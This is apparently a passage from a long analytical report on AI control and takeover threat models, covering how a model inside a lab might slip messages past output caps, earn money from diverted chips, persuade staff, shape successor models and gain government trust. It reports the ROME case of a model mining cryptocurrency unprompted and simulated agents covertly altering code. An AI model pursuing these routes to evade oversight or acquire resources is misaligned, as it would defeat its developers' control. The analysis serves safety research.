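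An experiment by Rinberg and colleagues suggests that useful advice can require very little data. Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, attempted a problem and then asked ten yes-or-no questions about it. The larger Claude Opus answered each question with one bit, and Haiku revised its solution. This recovered 23–72% of the performance gap between the two models on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones. Some of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work, since on the easier problems it did nearly as well when it answered the questions itself. Opus's answers mattered more on programming problems and on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects.

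This method was meant to let developers tighten the cap. It also suggests that a strong model behind an extremely tight cap could still help a weaker model already running outside. A model that can't move its weights out might therefore not need to, if it can direct other models that are good enough for the task.

### Losing the weights and losing control of the outputs

A developer can't recall stolen weights or monitor the copies a thief runs. If it loses control only of the model's outputs, the developer can still stop the model, which remains on its machines, but people and computers outside may be acting on what the model sends.

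Weight theft and rogue deployment can each happen without the other. A thief might steal the weights of an obedient model, and a rogue deployment might work for months inside the cluster without trying to move its weights. Greenblatt acknowledged that attackers who took over a data centre could run the model there, unmonitored, without uploading the weights. He thought this would be considerably less bad than theft, though it could still cause huge problems.

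Protecting the outputs is harder, because someone or something has to understand them. A device that only counts bytes can't tell a routine invoice from a fraudulent one. In its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered how the model might spread a harmful plan to other copies of itself by editing shared code, sending internal messages or asking users to post something on social media. Anthropic relied mainly on automated monitors and attentive employees to notice such attempts. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one monitor covered 25% of the impactful actions by common coding agents and only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools. Researchers reviewed about 50 cases a week by hand.

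A developer could also restrict the form of the outputs. A commenter on the post by Rinberg and colleagues proposed letting a weaker, trusted model take all the actions while a stronger, untrusted one only answers its yes-or-no questions. This would make it very hard for the stronger model to get a hidden flaw into software, because it never writes any of the code. The developer would lose some performance, since ten answers recovered only part of the difference between Haiku and Opus. A company that has spent billions on its best model may not accept that loss for most of its work.

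### Is a model that can't copy itself out harmless?

The best argument that an unauthorised copy of a model running inside the lab is harmless is that the hardware's owner can switch it off. Shutting down the cluster stops every copy on it at once. Until then, as Anthropic notes, staff could notice and investigate unexplained use of the chips, and the model also has to get past safeguards that the company adds later. None of these controls apply to a copy running elsewhere.

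But a copy running elsewhere faces its own problems, including the cost of chips. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it thought an escaped copy might well shut down for lack of money or because of a technical fault. It rated the potential for catastrophe from escape lower than for most of the other dangers it considered. A cap on outgoing data does nothing to prevent several of those other dangers, in which a model misuses its position inside the company, for example by sabotaging safety research or tampering with its successors' training data. The low rating for escape depends partly on Opus 4.6's limited ability to support itself, so it is a poor guide to more capable models.

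Switching off the cluster also doesn't undo what the model has already done, such as a payment that has reached someone else's account or an order that a factory has shipped. The model therefore has to gain something that will outlast the cluster before the owner shuts it down. Trying to move the weights produces an unusual amount of traffic, which may prompt the owner to act sooner. A few short messages a day don't stand out in the traffic, and if nobody reads them, the owner may have no reason to shut anything down.

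A cap may not keep the weights inside if the model can influence the people who manage the cap. Anthropic offers its main models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so it needs approved ways to send weights to other companies' data centres. A model might persuade or deceive an employee into approving another such transfer, and its message would easily fit under any cap.

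## Turning processor time into money, 2024 to 2026

A model that controlled a cluster could try to earn money without moving its weights, because invoices, trading orders and cryptocurrency transfers easily fit under a cap on outgoing data. Money would be useful early on, because it could pay for people's time and for computers outside the lab.

The possible sources of income differ mainly in what they require besides chips:

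| Route | What it needs besides compute | Where it would show up |
|---|---|---|
| Renting out chips | Customers, a company or account that can contract with them, and a connection through which they can use the machines | Network traffic, job records, missing capacity |
| Mining cryptocurrency | A wallet to receive coins and a slow connection to the currency's network | Outgoing traffic, busy chips with no job to explain them |
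| Selling work done by models | Clients, an account on a marketplace (usually with a verified identity) and a way to receive payment | The marketplace's checks, clients' complaints, outgoing messages |
| Trading | Starting capital, a brokerage account, market data coming in and orders going out | The broker's records, network traffic |
| Using the company's own funds | An employee's approval, or payment authority that the company has delegated | Accounts, supplier records, audits |

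Fraud and theft could also bring in money, but victims, banks and police look for the culprit and can freeze the proceeds.

Cryptocurrency mining requires the least cooperation from other people. Miners run calculations that secure a cryptocurrency's ledger, and the currency's software pays them in new coins without checking their identity. A program can hold those coins without a bank account. However, most suppliers want ordinary money, and the exchanges that convert coins into it usually verify their customers, so spending the coins usually still requires a legal person.

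### What diverted chips would earn

Suppose a model diverts 10,000 H100s, which is 1% of the million-chip cluster in the earlier calculation. The most it could earn by renting them out is

income per day = chips × 24 hours × price per chip-hour

At $2.50 an hour this comes to $600,000 a day, or about $219 million a year, if customers pay for every hour.

Current prices vary a lot. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the prices that 75 providers post, and gives a November 2026 median of $1.60 for a group of chips that includes the H100 and some cheaper models. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) cites a market median near $3.39 for the H100 alone, within a range of about $2 to $12. Narahari writes for Akash, which rents out chips. The table gives the yearly income at these prices. Diverting 1% of a much smaller cluster of 10,000 chips would free a hundred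 chips.

| Chips diverted | At $1.60 an hour | At $2.50 an hour | At $3.39 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.4 million | $2.2 million | $3.0 million |
| 10,000 | $140 million | $219 million | $297 million |
| 100,000 | $1.4 billion | $2.2 billion | $3.0 billion |

The lowest column is probably the most realistic, though still too high. A hidden seller could lose the chips whenever an engineer wanted them back, so it would be offering interruptible capacity, which Narahari prices below $2. It couldn't say where the machines were or who owned them, and customers willing to overlook this would expect a discount. They would also need to connect to the cluster and get their results out, which a default block on outbound traffic like Anthropic's should prevent.

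Mining cryptocurrency on the same chips would bring in far less. A currency typically issues new coins on a schedule that doesn't depend on how many people mine, so each additional miner reduces what the others earn. New miners keep joining until the coins are worth little more than the electricity used to mine them. Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that are vastly better at mining than an H100. Ethereum, once the main currency mined on graphics chips, stopped using mining in 2022.

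An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or 16.8 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs about $1.34 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If mining earns roughly the cost of the electricity, 10,000 chips would make about $13,400 a day, or $4.9 million a year, which is 3.5% of the lowest rental estimate. A miner paying for electricity would only break even, but a model using the lab's electricity would keep all the revenue. Mining is therefore a poor way to make a lot of money, but it might pay for a model's first computing power outside the lab. A hundred chips would earn about $49,000 in a year, enough to rent an eight-chip server elsewhere for 75 days at $3.39 per chip-hour.

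### The ROME case

There is one published case of a model mining cryptocurrency on its developer's chips. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, an open-source model that writes and runs software. The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns rewards.

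Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the model had started these actions itself. It had used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency, and in one case it had opened a remote-access connection to an outside address.

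None of this was requested in a prompt or needed for the tasks. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning can lead a model to take hazardous, unauthorised actions spontaneously, and calls them "instrumental side effects" of using tools under this kind of training. The team then built training data about security and staying within limits. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, from March 2026, adds that the researchers tightened the restrictions on the model, and that neither they nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment.

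The paper's account of the incident omits how many chips ROME used, how long the mining lasted, who controlled the wallet that would have received the coins, and how much ROME earned, if anything. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether ROME turned compute into money or only started to.

The word "instrumental" suggests that the mining served some further goal, but the paper describes no plan to spend the money. ROME may simply have reproduced a familiar pattern while trying things out, since its training data included code from about a million public software repositories, and public code includes many mining programs. If so, the case is weaker evidence that models seek money, though the chips were used for mining either way.

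ROME was also not a very capable model. It solved 57% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that leading models have since outgrown, and 25% of those in a harder test of command-line work. Starting to mine evidently takes little skill, but mining unnoticed is harder, and ROME was detected through its network traffic. The researchers acknowledge that their first warning did not come from the training curves, so a more careful diversion on a cluster with weaker network monitoring might have lasted much longer.

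### What agents can earn from paid work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked in November 2024 whether AI agents running outside anyone's control could support themselves. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents earning money and spending it on more compute. It estimated that the agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5% of the existing market in one kind of email fraud against businesses. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $200 million would rent about 9,100 H100s for a year, enough to run about 91,000 copies of the model at the ten copies per chip used in the earlier calculation.

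The 5% share is an assumption, however, and METR had no data on agents' earnings to check it against. There is now better evidence about what agents could earn from lawful work. The Remote Labor Index (Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues, October 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, 3D design and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent passes if its version is at least as good. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

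Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a pass rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. The Decoder gives 16.1% and puts the combined value of the test's 240 projects at $144,000, an average of $600 each. Multiplying this average by the pass rate gives a rough idea of what a model would earn per project if clients paid only for acceptable work. The last column shows the most the Center let each model spend on a project.

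| Model | Pass rate | Expected income per project | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |

If it always spent up to the limit, an agent that had to buy its own compute would have roughly broken even with Opus 4.8 and lost money with the other two. The Center chose limits that most projects wouldn't reach, so actual costs were lower and some agents might have made a profit. But the income estimate could be too high. Scale AI, which developed the test with the Center, gives a median price of only $200, so a few expensive projects make up much of the total value. At the median price, Fable 5's expected income falls to $32.

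A model inside a lab wouldn't pay for its compute, so it could charge almost nothing. But it would struggle to keep clients, because about 84% of them would receive work they could reasonably reject, and a marketplace account with that record wouldn't last long. The model could accept only jobs it is good at, or deliver only its successes, but it would have to recognise which those were. The Center built an automated judge from a leading agent and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, whereas humans had passed 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of it. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice.

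These limits may not last. Fable 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, and the pass rate has risen more than sixfold since the test began. Agents may also need little prompting to look for work. Axios mentions one, built by the engineer Dan Botero, that set out to find a job without being told to.

### How long machine work keeps its price

Selling work looks far more profitable than renting out chips if clients keep paying human rates. The median freelance project takes a professional about 11.5 hours, so $200 is about $17 an hour, or $35,000 for a working year. In the earlier calculation, 1% of a large cluster did 6,000 worker-years of thinking a day. At freelance rates, that would be worth about $209 million a day, over 500 times what the same chips would earn in rent at $1.60 an hour.

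No seller could collect anything close to that. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put Anthropic's annualized revenue at over $25 billion in early 2026, or about $68 million a day, for an entire company with a sales staff and some of the best models in the world. A hidden workforce on 10,000 chips would not earn three times as much, because a worker-year of thinking doesn't yield a full year's worth of finished jobs, and running more copies of a model doesn't bring in more clients.

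Prices also fall quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. If the market price of a fixed kind of machine work falls 13-fold a year, it halves every 3.2 months. A model that sells a constant amount of this work, starting at an income of R dollars a year, will earn in total

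R ÷ ln 13 ≈ 0.39 R

where ln 13 is the natural logarithm of 13, about 2.56. This is less than five months' income at the starting rate, however many years the model keeps selling.

That calculation assumes that competition pushes prices down to cost and that the model never improves. A model with abilities nobody else offers could charge more for a while. A model that controls a research cluster could also keep improving itself, or train a successor, and move on to more valuable work as the price of its old work falls. Falling prices are a bigger threat to an escaped copy that can't afford to train anything.

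An hour of chip time has held its value much better. Sarı's median price for the newest chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although the mix of chips on offer changed. SemiAnalysis reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices as demand from AI companies grew. Better models get more useful work out of each chip-hour, so the hour can become more valuable even as each task becomes cheaper. Owning chips is therefore a more durable source of income than owning a fixed stock of AI workers, but the model doesn't own the chips.

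Trading would require no clients and wouldn't be exposed to falling wages. The main obstacle is that profit depends on starting capital, which compute doesn't supply. Suppose a model begins with $100,000 and makes 1% every trading day, far more than successful investment funds make. It would have $1.2 million after a year of 250 trading days and would need about 3.7 years to reach $1 billion. Growth would slow well before then, because large orders move prices against the trader. The model could practice on past data inside the cluster, but old prices don't show how the market would have reacted to the model's orders. If the cluster went offline, it would also lose the live prices that most trading depends on.

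### When the owner sells the capacity

The legal owner of a cluster can turn processor time into money much more easily. SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, owns the Colossus data centres around Memphis. Its AI business lost about $6.4 billion in 2025, according to *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May 2026, SpaceX began selling capacity to a competitor.

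According to SpaceX's IPO prospectus, Anthropic agreed to pay the company $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use about 325,000 Nvidia chips, with a lower fee in the first two months. This works out at about $5.27 per chip-hour. In June, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 chips, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). That is $11.46 per chip-hour. Reflection, a smaller AI company, agreed to pay $150 million a month, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

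Anthropic's fee covers storage, ordinary processors and fast networking as well as chip rental. Google may be paying more because the chips it rents are newer. Sean Cray, an analyst at Moody's, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX can charge a premium because its customers need the capacity immediately, while a large new data centre can take years to build.

Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX's AI revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third. At the agreed rates, Anthropic and Reflection would have paid $4.2 billion of the third-quarter revenue. Google's payments had not yet started. The rest includes income from the social network X and SpaceX's model, Grok.

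This is good evidence that a lack of demand for compute would not hold a model back. In a shortage, someone with a large cluster can turn it into billions of dollars within a few months. But SpaceX could do so because customers knew what they were buying and from whom. A court can enforce the contracts. Google could end its deal if SpaceX didn't supply the chips by the end of September, and either side can end the Anthropic deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months. A hidden seller can offer none of these assurances. The gap between the $5.27 that Anthropic pays and the price of less than $2 for interruptible chips gives some idea of what the assurances are worth, although the two products differ in other ways too.

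### Side income and the company's budget

Even the better estimates of side income are small beside the money that already passes through a leading lab. Renting out 10,000 chips at $1.60 an hour would bring in $140 million a year. Anthropic's monthly fee to SpaceX is about nine times that. Its stock market listing in November 2026 raised roughly $81 billion, according to the Associated Press, or about 580 years of that rental income.

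A model would gain more from a little influence over the lab's spending than from a hidden business on its chips. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Steering 1% of that spending would direct almost $100 million, while renting out 1% of a million-chip cluster for three months would earn $35 million. The lab also has a legal identity, a credit record and suppliers willing to deal with it, so buying chips and other hardware with its money would be far easier than with cryptocurrency from an anonymous wallet.

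Access to this money depends on people and payment controls, which extra compute does not directly weaken. A company can require a second person to approve each large payment, check that a new supplier exists, and match invoices against deliveries. Its bank and auditors also look for irregularities. A model that tried to send $100 million to its own account would have to get past all of these checks, and the attempt would leave a record even if it succeeded.

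The model may not need its own account, though. Payment controls mostly look for money going to the wrong recipient or leaving without approval. If a model persuades staff that the company needs something, and they approve buying it from a real supplier, those controls are much less likely to stop the purchase.

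## Influence through a lab's staff, products and successor models, 2025 and 2026

A model can influence the world outside a lab through the lab's staff, for example when they approve a purchase on its advice. Blocking the cluster's connections doesn't prevent this, because the lab runs the cluster to use and sell what it produces. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a lab's internal use of AI as upstream of its public products, because what the lab does with its internal models determines what it later releases, and when.

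A model inside the lab could affect the world by advising staff, shaping products that more than a billion people use, or helping to train its successors. Network isolation does not stop any of these, because an authorised person takes the result out of the isolated network.

### Advice that staff act on

Suppose staff ask a model to compare three suppliers of cooling equipment. The model recommends one, an employee checks some of the figures and approves the choice, and the company signs a contract. The model only has to skew the recommendation, because the company then makes the purchase through its ordinary procedures. If all three suppliers are acceptable, the model can do this without lying. It can change the ranking by adjusting how much weight it gives to price, reliability and delivery dates, and a reviewer would find no mistake. But choosing among acceptable options usually gains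 the model little. To get something the company would never want, it has to argue for a bad option, which is easier to catch.

The extent of this influence depends on how much work staff delegate to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the delegation of AI research into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it. Delegation of the work itself is nearly complete. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time.

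Machines now do most of the review too. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those, or one in every one to two million of all transcripts. That counts only dedicated safety review. The employees who asked for the work presumably look at much of it too, though perhaps not closely. Stopping an agent can also be slow. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to stop the run.

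Decisions are the least delegated part of AI research and development. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of this work at the company, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the model does most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve it. According to the report, people still choose the broad directions and decide whether to train or release a model. Pistillo and colleagues take the increase as a sign that high-level decisions are passing to agents. It is good evidence of rapid delegation, but not yet evidence that models decide what the company does.

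The pressure to delegate more is strong. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a process:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Here h is the share of time spent waiting for people, and s is how many times faster the model does its own part. If h is 0.8, even an infinitely fast model makes the work only 1.25 times faster. Removing the waiting without speeding up the model makes it five times faster. Some of the waiting time probably comes from sessions that people leave open while they do something else, so the real gain would be smaller. Still, a lab in this position gains much more by letting a model proceed without asking than by giving it more chips.

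### How well models argue

To get a bad option approved, a model has to argue for it persuasively. The best evidence on how well models argue comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

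The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
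| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

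In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, more than three times the 6.6 pence that canvassers achieved. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

These effects faded. Among the people the researchers surveyed again a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Fading matters less if the model needs only one decision, such as signing a contract, which remains in force even if the signer later has second thoughts.

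Persuasion of this kind needs very little compute. Six replies of 294 words are about 2,400 tokens, which one chip could generate in about five seconds at the speed assumed in the earlier calculation. If the model also produced a hundred tokens of private reasoning for each token it sent, the conversation would take the chip about eight minutes. A cluster could run millions of these conversations at once, far more than a lab has employees.

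### Products and their users

The lab's products reach a much larger audience. To influence that audience, a model inside the lab would first have to change how the public model behaves, through either its training data or its system prompt. The change would have to get past the company's tests. Users would then have to raise a subject affected by the change, and enough of them would have to act in a way that helped the internal model.

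Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something close to the later steps. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. On a finer scale, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, about a tenfold difference.

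A one-point shift in opinion across a billion users would be ten million people, enough to matter in close elections if the effect held outside the experiment. But the shift would be on a single policy, and a model would need some way to benefit from it. A slant is also hard to hide from a billion users. Stix and colleagues recount that xAI's Grok 3 had a standing instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The instruction became public, and an xAI engineer seemingly confirmed it. A bias in a model's weights would be harder to find than a written instruction, though outsiders could still compare the model's answers with those of its competitors.

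Open persuasion works better, but it requires people to take part. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for its effects in the 2026 US midterm elections and found little. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted answered its chatbots, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters targeted. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans did most of the spending on AI-generated adverts and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence, since polls miss for many reasons, but the low response rate is hard to dismiss.

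Tadepalli deliberately leaves out cases where an AI runs the platform and decides what people see. The persuasion experiments don't measure the damage that a lab's public models could do if corrupted, without changing anyone's mind, through the software they write and the tasks they carry out for users.

### Staff who expect manipulation

Getting people to listen is much less of a problem inside a lab, because employees read a model's arguments for one design or another all day as part of their job. Their situation is therefore closer to the open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment than to the covert one, even if the model hides why it prefers an answer.

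Lab staff also know more about the subject than the participants did, they can run the code, and many know that a model might try to mislead them. Knowledge seems to help a little. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. An engineer who can test a claim in ten minutes should be much harder to fool with many false ones. This protection is weakest for questions that nobody can test quickly, such as which line of research will produce results in two years.

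Just knowing that the other party is an AI may not help people resist persuasion. In studies described in Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), participants discussed everyday questions, such as the best time of day to exercise, with what they believed was either an AI or a person. A language model wrote the replies in both cases. People who thought they were talking to an AI were persuaded more. They also argued back less, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind. Warning people that the AI is trying to persuade them might work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief warning gave some protection.

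Experienced people still need to check the information they are given. The Transmitter describes a study in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents, who averaged seven to nine years of experience, followed those prices as closely as students did, but mostly denied it. Access to AI advice can also make people less willing to admit uncertainty. In the first two studies in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI advice declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time, while people who could consult an AI hardly ever did. In a later study of 812 people, putting money on the answers did not significantly increase their willingness to decline to answer.

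The closest evidence about researchers comes from an Anthropic trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, on how AI agents influence experts' research decisions. Pistillo and colleagues report that, 86% of the time, people chose the option their agent had secret instructions to favour. They don't say how often people would have chosen that option anyway, so the size of the effect is unclear. Even so, 86% is too high to assume that expertise protects people from this influence.

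Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a lab could give its staff deliberately flawed proposals and count how many they reject, much as US airport security projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Such tests probably overstate how well reviewers do in practice, since they behave differently when they suspect a test. But a lab whose staff approved most of the flawed proposals would know that requiring a second signature on large payments gave it little protection.

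### Training the next model

A model could also affect the world through its successors, by influencing the training data, rewards or code that shape them. This works only if a successor acquires the aim its predecessor intended, the company's tests fail to detect that aim, and staff deploy the new model.

Models already have the access they would need for the first step. They generate and filter training data, supply rewards during training and write most of the research code. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Anthropic has also built agents that propose ideas and run experiments on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and these agents outperformed human researchers. Agents that are good at this research are useful for safety, but the same expertise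 would also help them influence a successor.

There is less evidence that models would misuse this access. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The scenarios were artificial, so they show that models can behave this way but not how often they would in real work. Tests might not catch any resulting misalignment. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish Hacker-Opus, a model Anthropic trained to be misaligned, from the company's normal models.

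Pistillo and colleagues worry about a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation passes its faults to a more capable one. To do this on purpose, a model would need a way to give another model a particular aim, a problem its developers haven't solved. Later training may also remove the aim. If the aim has an 80% chance of surviving each generation, it has a 41% chance of surviving four (0.8⁴). A fault can spread without any planning by the model, for example if each generation learns from data that the last one wrote, but such a fault is less likely to serve any one model's interests.

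Compute matters more for influence through successors than for influence through advice or products, because training a successor can take a large part of a cluster. A model that controlled the cluster could train one in secret, but that successor would have no users or official role. It would have to replace the official model or take over its work to gain influence outside the lab.

### From the data centre to government permission

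Two publications from April 2025 describe how influence inside a company could grow into control of much more. Stix and colleagues imagine a company that tells an AI to improve AI research. The AI cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developers give it harder work and more autonomy. Ethics reviews, legal checks and attempts to change its goals slow it down. It learns that it makes more progress by working around them, and training reinforces the habit. Over time it gains access to more computers and other agents, and could eventually control the company covertly.

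In another scenario from the same paper, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next system. Some of them use it to gain power for themselves, which could end in a coup against an elected government. The paper also suggests that governments might come to depend on a company's "oracular" AI for advice without anybody planning it. Outsiders might have little warning, because progress from better software doesn't require a new data centre that they could see. In the paper's example, AI researchers raise the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to ninefold. The company would then make what had been a year's progress in six months, since 9^0.5 = 3.

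*AI 2027* is a scenario in which a fictional company's model, Agent-4, does most of the company's research and secretly has aims of its own. Staff find signs of this, but in one of the scenario's two endings the company keeps using the model because a Chinese competitor is close behind. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser, first to the company's leaders and later to the US government. It is very useful, and its warnings about falling behind China are persuasive. Officials let AIs direct the construction of factories and robots in special economic zones, which gives the AIs the physical resources to do without people. In the other ending, the company slows down and regains control.

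Agent-5 gains its influence without having to break out of its data centre, because officials give it what it needs. That part of the story is plausible, since a government that fears losing a race has an obvious reason to accept help from the best available system. People also already make the argument about China, so it doesn't take a superintelligence to invent it.

Both accounts are scenarios, and the evidence supports some of their steps much better than others. When Stix and colleagues wrote, there was no public evidence of what internal systems could access. Labs have since reported delegating a great deal of work to these systems, which supports that part of both scenarios. The evidence that a model could secretly shape its successor comes mostly from simulations. The last step, in which officials give an AI authority over large parts of industry, is still fiction. It would also require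 officials to trust one system when they may be getting conflicting advice from competing companies, their own agencies and other models.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the assumption that a capable enough AI will end up with power. They define capability as what a system can do, and power as its ability to change the world around it. People who fear superintelligence often assume that society can't stop capability from leading to power, so they concentrate on giving the system the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power through access restrictions, monitoring, audits and ways to shut it down. They expect companies to have good commercial reasons to keep control of their systems, because a system that nobody can control makes costly mistakes.

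They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI outperforms experts at persuasion, but their participants risked at most £1, and people often give to charity willingly, so the prediction could still be right. Even then, it may not reassure a lab much, because an employee who approves a well-argued proposal doesn't think it is against the company's interests.

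Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They now call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they still expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Winning a government's lasting trust is an extremely open-ended task.

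Institutions may hand over power voluntarily. Access restrictions work only while the owner wants to keep them, and a useful system gives the owner reasons to relax them. Each permission can be sensible on its own. If an agent has made a thousand good decisions about experiments, requiring approval for the next one looks like a waste of time, especially if a competitor no longer does. The 80% waiting time at Anthropic shows how tempting it could be to drop the requirement.

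Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that most institutions will adopt AI more slowly than AI labs, which use their own products, employ enthusiasts and can test a lot of the work automatically. Hospitals, banks and ministries have more to lose from a bad decision and often have to explain it to a regulator. But a model inside a leading lab may gain influence even if most institutions don't adopt it. If the lab's leaders trust it, they can spend billions of dollars as it recommends and pass its advice on to governments.

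Much of this influence doesn't depend on controlling compute. A model running on a handful of chips could advise a chief executive, and if the chief executive followed its advice, it would have more influence than a million hidden copies that nobody consults. A hidden copy can present its conclusions as official work only by getting them into the output of a model that staff already use. Openly seizing the cluster would leave the model with less influence, because people who learned of it would stop taking its advice.

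Compute can still help a model earn trust. The model can use more computation to give better answers, prepare for a conversation by simulating the person it will talk to, and train a successor that is more useful than anything a competitor offers. These advantages matter most before the model has gained a trusted role, or when it must defend that role against competitors. Once the role is secure, what the model can achieve depends more on which decisions people let it make.

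People can also reverse those decisions, for example after a scandal, a change of leadership or the discovery of a single lie. Influence through staff is therefore easier to lose than money or hardware, though it is also easier to gain. A model that expected to lose that influence would have to use its position to obtain something the company couldn't withdraw, such as machines that someone else controls.

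## Obtaining chips, power and machines, 2025 and 2026

Machines outside the lab would be harder to take away from a model than the lab staff's trust, but machines take longer to obtain. Suppose a company acting for the model wants 100,000 AI chips in a new data centre and has all the money it needs, whether the model earns it or persuades the lab to spend it. Somebody still has to make the chips, build the data centre, supply the power and install everything.

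### From an order to a running chip

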